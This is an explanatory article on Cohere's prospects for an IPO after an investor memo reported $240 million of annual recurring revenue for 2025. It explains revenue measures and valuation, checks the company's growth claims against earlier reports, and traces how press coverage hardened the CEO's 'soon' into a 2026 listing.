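# Cohere's prospects of going public after its $240 million revenue memo

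## Cohere, recurring revenue and what a public listing is

Cohere is a Toronto company that develops artificial intelligence models for businesses and governments. It is a private company, owned by its founders, staff and investors, and its shares do not trade on an exchange. In February 2026 CNBC reported on a memo in which Cohere told investors that its annual recurring revenue had reached roughly $240 million in 2025. (Amounts here are in US dollars unless marked C$.) The news revived talk of an initial public offering, or IPO, the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Bellan (2026) linked the revenue to an IPO in the headline *Cohere's $240M year sets stage for IPO*, and a week later the analyst Patience (2026) wrote of a listing that same year in *Cohere's Multilingual & Sovereign AI Moat Ahead of a 2026 IPO*.

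As of 6 December 2026, Cohere has not listed. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the *Wall Street Journal* in November that the timing was still uncertain, according to Rieger (2026), in *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* How much the memo should have raised expectations depends partly on what recurring revenue measures and partly on what Cohere would gain from a listing that it can't get from private investors.

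### The company and its products

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, all former University of Toronto students, founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez and Frosst came from Google Brain, an AI research division, according to Quartz's *What is Cohere*. Gomez and seven others wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to read, write and analyse it).

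Cohere sells only to organisations and has no significant mass-market chatbot business. Its core models are called Command. In May 2026 it released Command A+ as open source, and a compressed version needs only two Nvidia H100 processors, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's report *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026). A two-processor machine is small by the standards of the field, so a bank can put one in its own server room.

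The other main product is North, a platform where a customer's employees set up AI agents, programs that carry out a task over several steps. North connects to a company's internal documents and office software, and staff describe in ordinary language what they want done. According to Cohere's own case study, relayed by 智东西, the American cloud company CoreWeave took 90 days to add an earlier version to its customer support, where it collects details from customers, looks up technical documents and helps pass problems on to engineers. North 2 followed on 5 October 2026 and can remember earlier sessions. Customers can also run other developers' models inside North, as AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI models and applications* notes, so Cohere can sell the platform to organisations that prefer another developer's model.

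Much of Cohere's appeal is that customers can run its software on their own premises or in a walled-off part of a commercial cloud. North can also run on a network with no outside connection. Wang reported for Reuters, in *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus*, that Cohere shifted its strategy towards such private deployments in the third quarter of 2024, with a focus on finance, healthcare and government. Its customers include the Royal Bank of Canada and Thales Canada, part of the defence and technology group Thales.

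Governments also want sovereign AI, meaning AI that they can run under their own control, with the data under their own jurisdiction. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*, places Cohere among the companies outside the United States and China that are trying to meet this demand, but says the company has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Investors in a Cohere listing would therefore be betting mostly on customers who value control over their data, and much less on Cohere having the strongest model.

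### Recurring revenue and booked revenue

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force on a given date. Trailing revenue is the revenue a company has booked under accounting rules over the past twelve months. The two can differ a great deal even when both are reported honestly.

Suppose a software developer signs a customer on 1 December to a contract worth $12 million a year. The contract is in force on 31 December, so it adds the full $12 million to ARR. But the developer has delivered only one month of service and can book only about $1 million of revenue for that calendar year. If the customer stays, the developer earns the other $11 million over the following eleven months. If the customer can cancel and does so at the end of May, the developer will have earned $6 million in total from a contract it had counted as $12 million of ARR.

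Growth widens the gap between ARR and the year's revenue. If the same developer starts the year with no customers and signs one such contract on the first of every month, it has twelve contracts and an ARR of $144 million by 31 December. The January contract has brought in $12 million by then, the February contract $11 million, and so on down to $1 million for December, for a total of $78 million in revenue. A reader who took the ARR figure for the year's sales would overstate them by nearly 85 percent. ARR is still a reasonable guide to next year's revenue if the customers stay and keep paying the same amount.

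ARR also has no fixed accounting definition. Each company decides whether a contract counts from the signature or from the day the software goes live, whether a paid trial counts, and how to treat customers who pay by usage and may use less next month. News reports about Cohere sometimes give "annualized revenue" instead, which Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025) describes as a projection of a company's sales over a year. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying revenue from a recent month or quarter. The result is close to ARR for a business with steady subscriptions, but may not be if it is based on an unusually good month.

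Accountants book revenue month by month, as in the example, when the seller hosts the service. When the seller hands over software for the customer to run on its own machines, accounting rules often require it to book much of the licence fee at the handover. Revenue is then uneven, and in a strong quarter it can exceed the contract's yearly value. The difference matters for a company like Cohere, but the reported figures don't show how much of its business falls under each treatment. A prospectus, the document with audited accounts and risks that a company files before an IPO, would have to explain this.

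### Gross margin, valuation and secondary sales

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product. If the developer above spent $23.4 million delivering its $78 million of service, its gross margin would be 70 percent, about the average that Cohere gave its investors for 2025. An AI company's largest direct cost is usually computing, because every answer from a model uses processor time. CNBC reported that Cohere told investors it avoids much of this cost because its customers either use the models through a cloud provider's managed service or install them on their own machines. Customers who install the models themselves pay for the processors.

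Gross margin normally excludes the cost of training new models, which companies count as research and development, and the cost of salespeople. A company can therefore have a gross margin of 70 percent and still lose a lot of money. Gomez has spoken of reaching profitability by 2029, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*, which suggests that Cohere expects some years of losses first.

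A private company has no share price, so its valuation comes from the terms on which investors last agreed to put money in. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value before the new investment, and the post-money valuation includes that investment. The two are easy to confuse in reports of Cohere's latest financing, announced in October 2026. Bloomberg gave a valuation of $20.5 billion before the new money, with up to $5 billion to come, while Cohere gave C$35.7 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *'Frontier fatalism'*. Cohere's target of C$7 billion corresponds to Bloomberg's $5 billion, a rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar. At that rate, C$35.7 billion is $25.5 billion, so Cohere's figure is almost certainly the post-money valuation and assumes that the company raises the full amount. The new investors would then own just under a fifth of the company.

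A revenue multiple is a company's value divided by its yearly revenue or its ARR. Investors can use it to compare companies of different sizes if they use the same revenue measure for each. If investors valued the invented developer at $1.44 billion, that would be 10 times its ARR and about 18 times its trailing revenue. Comparing the first figure with another company's multiple of trailing revenue would make the developer look much cheaper than it is.

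In a secondary sale, existing shareholders sell their shares and the company receives none of the money. Cohere arranged one in October 2025, a month after investors had valued it at $7 billion. Current employees could sell some of their stakes to outside investors without waiting for a listing or a takeover, Bloomberg reported.

### Why companies list, and what it costs them

In an IPO, a company usually issues new shares and sells them to the public. Investment banks organise the sale, and existing owners may also sell some of their shares. Beforehand, the company publishes its prospectus and its executives hold a roadshow, a round of meetings with large investors. The banks use these meetings to judge what price the shares will fetch. Once trading begins, the market sets the price.

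Companies usually go public to raise capital. A listed company can sell shares to pension funds, mutual funds and private individuals, many of whom can't or won't invest in private companies, and it can sell more shares later. AI developers need a lot of money because processors and training runs are expensive. Cohere is to invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, as Dina reported. But Cohere can raise up to $5 billion privately, so the need for capital is a weaker reason for it to list than it was for earlier software companies, which had few other ways to raise that much.

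A listing also makes it easier for employees and investors to sell their shares. Startup staff take part of their pay in shares or options, and venture capital funds eventually have to return money to their own backers, commonly after about ten years. Secondary sales meet some of this need, but only when the company arranges or permits them, and it generally decides who may sell and how much. On an exchange, any shareholder can sell on any trading day once the lock-up ends (the period after an IPO, often six months, in which insiders agree not to sell).

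A listing can also make acquisitions easier. A listed company can pay for another business with its own shares, and the seller can look up what they are worth and turn them into cash. Private companies pay in shares too, but the seller has to accept a valuation that a handful of investors agreed, perhaps many months earlier, and then wait for a chance to sell. This matters somewhat to Cohere, which by Rieger's count made four acquisitions in 2026, all in Europe, although it made them without a listing.

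Going public also has drawbacks. The banks take a fee, which for a mid-sized American IPO is often 7 percent of the money raised. Disclosure probably matters more. Cohere can currently choose what it tells the public. It declined to comment on the figures in the February memo, and in October it declined to say how much of its fundraising target investors had already committed. A listed company has far less discretion, and competitors and customers read its filings as closely as investors do. It has to publish its losses, name or at least describe any customer on whom it heavily depends, and set out its legal risks. Cohere's would include a copyright lawsuit from a group of North American media companies, whose allegations it denies.

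Companies with shares on an American exchange normally report results every quarter. That can be awkward for a business that sells large contracts to banks and ministries, which buy slowly. If a big contract slips from late September into October, the company loses almost nothing over the year, but it may miss its quarterly forecast, and the share price may fall sharply. Private investors familiar with the company can wait for the contract to be signed.

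The last drawback is exposure to market swings, which begins before the first day of trading. On 6 November 2026, shortly before the AI developer Anthropic's IPO, potential investors doubted whether the company could start its roadshow on time, according to Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). Anthropic listed on 19 November and closed its first day with a market value of nearly $1.3 trillion. The next day, technology shares fell heavily and stock markets entered a correction, a drop of at least 10 percent from a recent peak. A company that needs the money has to list whatever the market conditions. Rieger, a journalist, infers that Cohere is probably in no rush because it has fresh government money and technology shares are falling, but Cohere has not given this as the reason.

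## The revenue figures: what the memo shows and leaves out

In the February 2026 memo, Cohere told investors that it had $240 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), against a 2025 target of $200 million. It also said that it had grown by more than 50 percent each quarter that year, with an average gross margin of around 70 percent. CNBC viewed a copy of the memo, and Hemmadi (2026) relayed the figures on 13 February in *Cohere tells investors its revenues have hit US$240M rate*, published by The Logic, a Canadian business newsroom. Cohere declined to comment on the figures to The Logic and BetaKit.

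Every figure comes from a memo Cohere wrote for its investors. Investors can sue a private company that misleads them, so there is little reason to think Cohere made up the $240 million, but it had plenty of room to choose what to count as revenue.

### A gross margin that hardly moved

Cohere told investors that its gross margin had risen by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) over the year, while ARR probably more than tripled. Many software companies' margins rise as they grow, because hosting and support cost less per customer. Cohere's cost of delivering its product apparently grew about as fast as its sales, which fits its description in the memo of adding computing power in proportion to customer demand.

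A 70 percent margin is also a little low for a company whose customers often supply their own processors. Sacra's *Cohere*, a profile by a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, says about 85 percent of revenue comes from private deployments. Direct costs took about 30 percent of revenue. Even if the other 15 percent of the business only covered its direct costs, it would account for half of the total, and each dollar of private deployment revenue would still have cost Cohere about 18 cents to deliver. Part of that probably pays engineers to install the models and connect them to customers' systems. If so, growth alone won't raise the margin much, since each new bank or ministry needs its own installation.

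*Cohere at $150M ARR*, which Asplund wrote for Sacra a few months before the memo, estimated Cohere's gross margin at 70 to 80 percent and called it similar to that of ordinary online software. Cohere's own figure is at the bottom of that range. That is still good for a company that develops its own models, and investors have more reason to worry about the costs that gross margin excludes.

### How the total grew during 2025

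Outsiders can check the memo against three earlier figures. In February 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported without naming its source that Cohere's annualized revenue had reached $70 million at the start of the year, more than triple its level the previous March. Reuters reported $100 million in May. BetaKit's *Cohere revenue reports paint mixed picture of growth* covered that figure alongside less flattering news from The Information. Cohere itself announced $150 million on 20 October.

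| Date | Amount | Measure as reported | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $70 million | Annualized revenue | Unnamed source, in The Information |
| May 2025 | $100 million | Annualized revenue | Reuters, relayed by BetaKit |
| 20 October 2025 | $150 million | Annualized revenue or ARR | Cohere, in Bloomberg |
| 2025, probably year end | $240 million | ARR | Investor memo, in CNBC |

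The revenue label changes partway through the table. Bloomberg called the October figure of $150 million annualized revenue, while BetaKit's *Aidan Gomez says Cohere could IPO “soon” as company holds secondary sale* called it ARR. The difference could matter because growth across the table looks oddly uneven. The figure rose 50 percent in five months, from $100 million to $150 million, and then apparently another 60 percent in ten weeks.

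The jump could have several innocent explanations. Companies and governments often sign large contracts in the last weeks of a budget year. Cohere may also have passed $150 million some time before it announced the figure. Or it may have calculated the October number by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, and the December number from signed contracts, including some that had not yet brought in any money. In that case, part of the jump would come from the change of measure. Cohere has not published enough to show which of these explanations apply.

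Much of the growth came from outside the United States. Asplund estimates that the American share of revenue fell from about 85 percent to about 55 percent in less than a year. If those shares apply to Sacra's ARR totals of $62 million for the end of 2024 and $150 million for October 2025, American ARR rose from about $53 million to $83 million, while ARR from other countries rose from about $9 million to $67 million. Those countries would then account for about two thirds of the increase, which fits Cohere's pitch to customers who want control over their own AI.

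If ARR rose in a straight line between the dates in the table and turned into revenue month by month, Cohere's 2025 revenue was about $125 million, roughly half its year-end ARR. Revenue could be higher if Cohere books a large part of its licence fees when it hands over the software, but $200 million would still be hard to reach. Before the October announcement, a source familiar with Cohere's operations told BetaKit that the company was on track for $200 million "in revenue" that year. The source almost certainly meant ARR, since Cohere's target for the year was $200 million of ARR.

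### Testing the 50 percent

Growth of 50 percent a quarter multiplies revenue by 5.06 over a year. To end 2025 at $240 million, Cohere would have had to start the year at about $47 million, or less if it grew by "more than" 50 percent a quarter, as the memo says. The Information's starting figure of $70 million and Sacra's of $62 million are both well above that. Reaching $240 million would take average growth of 36 percent a quarter from $70 million, or 40 percent from $62 million.

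The claim works better if the memo's quarters run from the end of March, which leaves only three quarterly increases. ARR would then have been about $71 million at the end of March, $107 million at the end of June, $160 million at the end of September and $240 million at the end of December. On this path, Cohere passes $100 million in mid-June and $150 million in mid-September. Reuters reported the $100 million about a month earlier, and Cohere announced the $150 million about a month later, which is a reasonable fit for round numbers. But if The Information was right about January, Cohere barely grew between January and March, so "throughout 2025" overstates how long the growth lasted.

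Cohere's statement in May 2025 supports the lower starting point. Cohere declined to comment on the revenue reports but said its monthly revenue had doubled since the beginning of the year, according to BetaKit. If $100 million in May was double the January level, Cohere started the year at about $50 million, close to the $47 million that four full quarters of 50 percent growth require. So Cohere's two statements agree, and both conflict with The Information's number. This may be because The Information's source counted signed contracts while Cohere counted the month's sales, but nobody has confirmed this.

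On these figures, Cohere's ARR grew between about 3.4-fold and fivefold in 2025. Even the lower rate, an increase of about 240 percent from the higher starting figure, exceeds the 2024 growth of two other companies that sell AI software to businesses. By Asplund's figures, Glean grew by 182 percent that year, to $110 million, and Writer by 200 percent, to $47 million. Cohere's growth looks slower beside that of developers of leading models. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $5 billion by July 2025, by Asplund's estimate, and Hemmadi judged that Cohere had both slower growth and a lower total than Anthropic or the French developer Mistral.

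The choice between 36 and 50 percent greatly affects a forecast, though it makes little difference to Cohere's size at the end of 2025. An investor who assumed ARR would keep growing 50 percent a quarter from $240 million would have expected it to reach $810 million by the end of September 2026.

### Growth since the memo

Cohere gave its next growth figure on 29 October 2026, when it announced its latest funding round. ARR had risen by more than 165 percent in the year to the end of September, according to *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Dina and 智东西 reported the same rate. None of the three gives a dollar amount, and Sacra's latest dollar figure for ARR is still the $240 million for 2025.

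Cohere's October 2025 announcement suggests a starting ARR of about $150 million, and the three-step path above gives $160 million. A rise of 165 percent multiplies the starting figure by 2.65, so ARR at the end of September 2026 was roughly $400 to $425 million. This estimate is not a published figure, and it would be wrong if Cohere had changed its definition of ARR or restated the earlier number.

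That is growth of 18 to 21 percent a quarter from the memo's $240 million, well under half the rate Cohere gave for 2025. Percentage growth normally falls as a company gets larger, because the same number of new contracts adds proportionally less to the total, but Cohere's growth seems to have slowed in dollars too. It added about $80 to $90 million of ARR in the last quarter of 2025, then an average of $50 to $60 million a quarter over the next three. The last quarter of 2025 may have been unusually good. If Cohere's sales are concentrated at the end of the year, the last quarter of 2026 could be strong as well.

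The 165 percent growth rate partly hides this slowdown because the twelve months it covers include that last quarter of 2025. At the end of December 2026, yearly growth will be measured from $240 million. If the recent pace holds, ARR will be around $470 to $515 million by then, and yearly growth will have dropped to about 100 percent. That is still fast, but a company preparing to sell shares would have to explain the drop to new investors.

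Cohere probably booked about $280 to $300 million in revenue over the twelve months to September 2026, if ARR grew steadily between the known points and turned into revenue month by month. This figure is more useful than ARR for comparing Cohere with companies that report under accounting rules, but it is at least as uncertain as the ARR estimate it is based on.

Francois Chadwick, Cohere's chief financial officer, credited the growth to the company's emphasis on security and running AI efficiently, 财联社 reported. Customers were facing rising computing costs and hackers who use AI. Sacra attributes the growth to new customers and to existing ones buying more after the launch of North, Cohere's agent platform.

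Acquisitions may also have contributed. Cohere has made four in 2026, by Rieger's count, and in April it announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German company that develops AI for businesses and governments. If Cohere adds an acquired company's contracts to its own ARR, the total rises when the deal closes, even without new sales. Neither 财联社 nor Sacra separates acquired revenue from the rest.

If the acquired companies brought in $50 million of ARR, a figure invented for illustration, Cohere would have ended September at $350 to $375 million without them, and its growth since December would have been 13 to 16 percent a quarter. Prospective shareholders would want to see growth from acquisitions separately from the rest, because Cohere has to pay for acquired revenue with cash or shares and can repeat the gain only by buying another company.

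### The projections of 2023

Cohere's record of forecasting revenue is mixed. In a 2023 slide deck for potential investors, it projected annualized revenue of $444.3 million by December 2024. According to BetaKit, The Information obtained the deck and reported in May 2025 that Cohere had fallen 85 percent short. That implies actual annualized revenue of about $67 million, close to the $70 million The Information had reported in February.

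Cohere had ARR of $13 million in late 2023, according to Datamation's *Canadian AI Startup Cohere Hits $7B Valuation*. It would have needed to grow about 34-fold in little more than a year to meet the projection, but it grew about fivefold.

Josh Gartner, Cohere's head of communications, told The Information that the company was now seeing the "hockey stick-shaped" growth it had anticipated (flat at first, then steeply upward), as customers put its products into wide use. He said the growth had come "slightly later than originally expected". The estimate for September 2026, $400 to $425 million, was still just below the $444 million Cohere had projected for December 2024. At its recent pace, Cohere would have passed $444 million between late October and early December 2026, almost two years late.

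Cohere beat its 2025 revenue target of $200 million by a fifth, but that target was less than half of what the pitch deck had projected for 2024. The missed projection is a reason to doubt Cohere's forecasts, though not the $240 million, which the memo reported as a result. A listing depends heavily on those forecasts, because investors who buy shares at a high multiple of revenue are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet.

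Gartner's explanation was at least partly right, since revenue did take off in 2025, as he said. The delay seems to have happened because large customers took longer than Cohere expected to move from trying out AI to paying for it across the organisation.

### From about 15 customers to 300

Along with the growth rate, Cohere announced in October 2026 that its customer count had risen 20-fold in a year, to 300. Dina's list of customers includes Bell Canada, Fujitsu, the Royal Bank of Canada, TD Bank and the accounting firm PwC.

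The customer figures are strange. A 20-fold rise to 300 customers means that Cohere had about 15 a year earlier, when its ARR was about $150 million, or about $10 million per customer. By September 2026 the average was about $1.4 million. If the original 15 were still paying the same amount, the 285 new customers were paying an average of about $0.9 million a year.

Fifteen is also hard to reconcile with what was publicly known in 2025. Datamation named seven organisations using Cohere's products around the time of the $7 billion valuation that September: Oracle, Dell, Bell, Fujitsu, SAP, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Healthcare of Ontario Pension Plan. Sacra adds LG and the software company Notion, and BetaKit adds Thales Canada. That makes ten well-known names, although Dell and SAP also help to sell Cohere's products to others. Cohere has also long sold model access to developers who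 pay by use, and there must have been more than a handful of them. Most likely, Cohere counts only some of its buyers as customers, perhaps those with contracts above a certain size or those that use North.

If the customer count is roughly right, it is good news for a listing. Losing one average contract would have removed nearly 7 percent of ARR when Cohere had 15 customers, but would remove only a third of one percent with 300. A few of the early customers may still supply most of the revenue, though. Twenty times as many customers brought in only 2.65 times as much ARR, so most of the new accounts must be fairly small, at least for now. They may grow, since a bank that starts with one department can extend North to the whole company, and Sacra's mention of expansions suggests that some customers are already doing this.

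### What Cohere has not disclosed

The most basic gap is that Cohere has not published its rules for which contracts count toward ARR, or at what value. Sacra notes that large customers have signed multi-year contracts. If the price of such a contract rises each year, Cohere could count either this year's fee or the average over the term. Using the average would make ARR higher than what customers actually pay in the early years.

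Cohere has not published its renewal rates, which may be the most important missing numbers. A company with $400 million of annual recurring revenue has to replace $20 million a year before it can grow if it keeps 95 percent of its contract value, and $80 million if it keeps 80 percent. Cohere may not know its long-term rate yet. By its own count, about 285 of its 300 customers joined within the past year, and most of them will not have reached a first renewal. Those on multi-year contracts won't decide whether to renew until 2027 or later.

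Cohere also has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers. Several customers have other ties to the company. Oracle has invested in it, and the Canadian government, which uses its AI services, has agreed to invest in the latest round. Such customers may be more loyal, but investors would want to know whether they buy on ordinary terms and how much of Cohere's growth depends on them.

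The memo's other large omission is Cohere's losses and cash use. Cohere told investors that its business model was capital-efficient and that avoiding heavy infrastructure costs let it spend more aggressively on winning customers and on research. At a gross margin of 70 percent, the estimated $125 million of revenue in 2025 would have left roughly $87 million for research, model training, salespeople and administration. Cohere raised $600 million from investors that year but has not reported how much of it was spent. Its goal of becoming profitable by 2029 doesn't show how large its losses will be before then.

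Cohere's 2025 figures may be a poor guide to later years. Since the memo, the company has bought other companies and set out plans to invest in long-term computing infrastructure for training its models. Sacra describes that investment as capital-intensive.

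## What Cohere's leaders have said about listing

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has made nearly all of its leaders' public comments about whether and when to list. Most of the talk of a 2026 listing goes back to one word he used on stage in London in October 2025.

### Talk of independence, and a finance chief from Uber

The earliest talk of a listing seems to have come from outside the company. In March 2024 Cohere was negotiating to raise at least $500 million at a valuation of $5 billion. Bloomberg News' *AI startup Cohere nears deal to raise funds at US$5 billion valuation* (2024) appeared with a video whose caption cited an AI venture capitalist's view that Cohere was "on a trajectory to go public". Cohere's leaders were talking about independence instead. In a 2023 interview, VentureBeat's *Cohere CEO and president discuss Nvidia and Oracle funding*, Martin Kon, then Cohere's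 president, took the company's latest funding round as proof that respected companies wanted to support an independent developer whose models aren't tied to one cloud provider.

At Toronto Tech Week in June 2025, Gomez said Cohere had years earlier been "very close" to accepting a takeover offer of at least $100 million. He was glad it had refused, and he now considered acquisition a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian AI firm Cohere to merge with German company Aleph Alpha* (2026). Gomez wasn't talking about an IPO, but if Cohere won't sell itself to a larger company, a listing is the obvious way for a big investor to cash out. He also called Cohere "not for sale", though chief executives often say this and later accept a high enough offer.

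In August 2025 Cohere hired its first chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick. BetaKit reported that he had been Uber's acting finance chief and had played a leadership role in its IPO. Cohere announced his appointment together with a $500 million funding round and the hiring of Joelle Pineau, a former head of AI research at Meta. PSP Investments, one of Cohere's investors, republished the statement as *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation to accelerate enterprise efficiency*. Patience later wrote that Chadwick "previously took Uber public", which overstates his role, since Nelson Chai was Uber's chief financial officer when it listed in May 2019.

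Cohere had gone six years without a finance chief, and Chadwick's appointment made a listing easier to prepare. But it gives little idea of which year Cohere might list, because a company that had just raised $500 million and was opening offices abroad would hire someone like Chadwick whether or not it wanted to list.

Chadwick himself has said little about a listing. He didn't mention one in an interview at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal, a few weeks after he joined, which BetaKit published as *Cohere’s new CFO on carving out space in a crowded AI market*. He talked about computing costs and regulation, and said he wanted rules that "allow capital to flow" to AI companies.

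### "Soon"

Cohere opened its secondary sale for employees on 20 October 2025. The next day, at the Bloomberg Tech conference in London, the Bloomberg journalist Lynn Doan asked Gomez about an IPO.

BetaKit gives the fullest account of Gomez's answer. He first told Doan that he didn't know when Cohere would list, holding up crossed fingers and saying he didn't want to "jinx" it. Within a minute or so, he turned serious and said he thought it would be soon, adding that Cohere was on a clear path to profitability. The headlines reported only the second answer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rival Cohere Looking to IPO ‘Soon,’ CEO Gomez Says* (2025) worded its opening sentence carefully, saying that Cohere was *hoping* to list soon.

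Gomez argued for a listing by saying that public investors would welcome a "pure play" AI company, meaning one with no other business. In 2025, most people who wanted to invest in the AI industry had to buy shares in large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which also earn money from shops, office software and other businesses. A listed Cohere would have let them invest in AI models directly.

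This was a decent argument at the time, but it depended on there being few listed developers of AI models. Bloomberg Law noted that Cohere's IPO would be one of the first by such a company. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, investors have been able to buy shares in a pure-play developer worth roughly 50 times Cohere's latest private valuation. Cohere could still attract investors who want a developer that concentrates on private deployments and sovereign AI, but that is a narrower group than the one Gomez had in mind in London.

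Doan also asked whether Gomez would consider a stock exchange in the United Kingdom, where he lives. Gomez said he would entertain it, but called access to capital the "core constraint". If the capital was there, he said, Cohere would be "rational economic actors and list wherever". His answer implies that Cohere would list to raise money. If he meant what he said, the October 2026 financing removed much of his reason to list soon.

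### The profit date

News reports differ slightly on Gomez's profit goal. BetaKit wrote in October 2025 that he expected Cohere to become profitable before 2029, and in February 2026 that he was aiming for profit by 2029. The journalist Roman Kutuzov, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Gomez expected a profit "sooner" than 2029. "Sooner" sounds like a reply to a question that already mentioned 2029. If so, the year was an outer limit that came up in conversation, and Cohere may have a different date in its own plans.

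Gomez supported the forecast by saying that Cohere's margins were like those of an ordinary online software business, while many competitors were "losing money per customer". He was comparing gross margins, which are little help in predicting when Cohere will make a profit overall.

A company can list before it makes a profit. But if Cohere had listed in 2026 and only just met its profitability goal, its new shareholders would have faced about two years of losses and wanted a fairly detailed plan for ending them. The goal is also out of date. Gomez gave it before Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, made its other European acquisitions and promised to invest in computing infrastructure in Canada. These deals and investments could easily delay profitability, or bring it forward if the acquired companies turn out to be profitable.

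### A job advert in January

Cohere's clearest statement about a listing is in a job advert that the press mostly overlooked. On 13 January 2026, Cohere advertised for someone to run its communications with investors (*Head of Financial Communications*, 2026). The person would design the company's strategy "as the organization prepares for an IPO and transitions to public company operations".

The new hire would help Chadwick prepare material for S-1 filings (the standard forms for registering an IPO with the American securities regulator), roadshows and the first quarterly results. Cohere wanted at least 12 years of experience, "strongly preferred" someone who had already been through an IPO, and offered the job in New York or San Francisco. This looks like preparation for an American listing, despite what Gomez had said about London.

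The advert is better evidence than "soon", since Cohere was offering to pay a senior person to prepare for an IPO. But it included no date, and companies often start this kind of preparation a year or two ahead. Mentioning an approaching IPO also helps with recruiting, because it suggests that new employees could soon sell their shares. Nearly eleven months after the advert, Cohere has not listed.

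### How the February memo became an IPO story

CNBC reported on the investor memo on 13 February 2026, a month after the advert. The memo passages in the report cover Cohere's revenue, margins and sales pipeline, and its plans to expand in Europe and develop North that year. Cohere told investors to expect another year of "rapid growth". None of the passages mentions an IPO. CNBC raised the subject itself, recalling what Gomez had said in October and adding that OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering listings.

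The memo probably didn't mention a plan to list, because CNBC clearly thought a listing was relevant and would almost certainly have reported any plan it found there. Private companies routinely send investors their results after the end of a year, so the memo itself is no sign of an approaching IPO.

On the same day, TechCrunch, a technology news site, published the story under the headline "Cohere's $240M year sets stage for IPO". The article has no new information about a listing. Bellan repeated the October remark and added that if "soon" meant 2026, Cohere might be competing for investors with OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had merged with the AI developer xAI. That condition is fair, but the headline omits it. BetaKit wrote that Cohere "flirts with an eventual public offering", which fits the evidence better. Hemmadi covered the same memo for The Logic without mentioning an IPO.

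A week later, Patience dropped the condition. The title of his analysis has Cohere "Ahead of a 2026 IPO", although nobody at Cohere had named that year. In the text he called the company "clearly preparing", citing the hiring of Chadwick and Pineau and the October remark. Hiring a head of AI research is odd evidence of preparation, but the job advert confirms that he was right about it.

The wording had begun to grow more definite much earlier. On the day of the London interview, the financial site Investing.com relayed Bloomberg's story as *Cohere CEO says AI startup aims for IPO ’soon’* (2025) and wrote in the first line that Cohere was "planning" to go public. Over four months, successive articles turned a tentative hope into a plan, and then into a plan with a year attached, each changing the previous version only slightly. A reader who saw several of these articles might have thought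 that several sources agreed, when almost all of them relied on the same interview.

### From "soon" to "uncertain"

Cohere's next big announcement, on 24 April 2026, was its merger with Aleph Alpha. Gomez talked about global expansion and customers who want control over their AI, both in the official statement, Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, and to the press. In a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, The Canadian Press described Cohere as "edging toward going public" but said it had never given a more precise timeline than "soon".

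Cohere promised that day that the merged company would have its headquarters in Canada and remain Canadian-owned, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push* (Hemmadi, 2026). That promise could complicate a listing, because a public company can't choose its shareholders as a private one can, and most of the money in an American IPO would come from Americans. Cohere could give its founders shares with extra votes, as many technology companies do, but that would keep control of the company in Canada, not necessarily ownership.

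By autumn the market had become less welcoming. *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) reports that in September investors were still buying the largest AI companies, but smaller deals further down the chain looked fragile and some companies had postponed their IPOs. When Cohere announced its funding round on 29 October, Chadwick spoke to Bloomberg about the money. He said the first part of the round included "most of it", Dina reported. His other reported remarks that week were about why Cohere was growing.

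In November Gomez told the *Wall Street Journal* that the timing of an IPO was uncertain, according to Rieger, who paraphrases him without giving his reasons. The Journal's headline attributed the statement to Cohere, which "says IPO timing uncertain despite surging revenue". The word "despite" looks like the Journal's own. It reflects the assumption in the February headlines that fast growth should lead to a listing, though Gomez had never said that it would.

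Gomez's position changed less than the shift from "soon" to "uncertain" suggests, since he had also told Doan that he didn't know when Cohere would list. Thirteen months later he gave roughly the same answer but left out "soon." He may have done so because the market had turned, Cohere had just raised money, or it had several acquisitions to absorb, any of which would be a good reason to wait.

After Anthropic's first day of trading, Gomez congratulated the company on X and wrote that "a very successful IPO is good for everyone". He added a dig, hoping that Anthropic would change its strategy to support "a healthy community of competitors". A high price for Anthropic would probably help Cohere get a good one, but Gomez did not mention Cohere's own plans in the post.

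### How much to believe

Gomez had good reasons to say "soon" whether or not he expected a listing in 2026. Employees who hold shares are more likely to stay if they expect to be able to sell them, and banks and ministries prefer suppliers that look permanent. On the day he spoke, outside investors were also considering whether to buy employees' shares in the secondary sale, and the prospect of a listing may have encouraged them. These incentives don't show that he was insincere, but he would probably have said much the same thing if the listing had been three years away, so his remark is weak evidence of the date.

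In December 2025, Cohere's CEO told reporters that the company was on "the right side" of the AI bubble (Jones, 2025, *Cohere on ‘the right side’ of the AI bubble, CEO says*). Two months later, Cohere told its investors in the memo that it was insulated from the "speculative excesses" around AI. A company planning an IPO would want people to believe this, but so would one seeking another private round, which Cohere later raised.

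Gomez's "uncertain" deserves more weight because it is the most recent statement. It was also mildly disappointing news for employees and early investors, and he had little to gain from saying it if Cohere was about to list. But he may have had a reason to play down a listing, since Cohere had just taken money from governments and private investors and may not have wanted to look as if it was already planning its next sale of shares.

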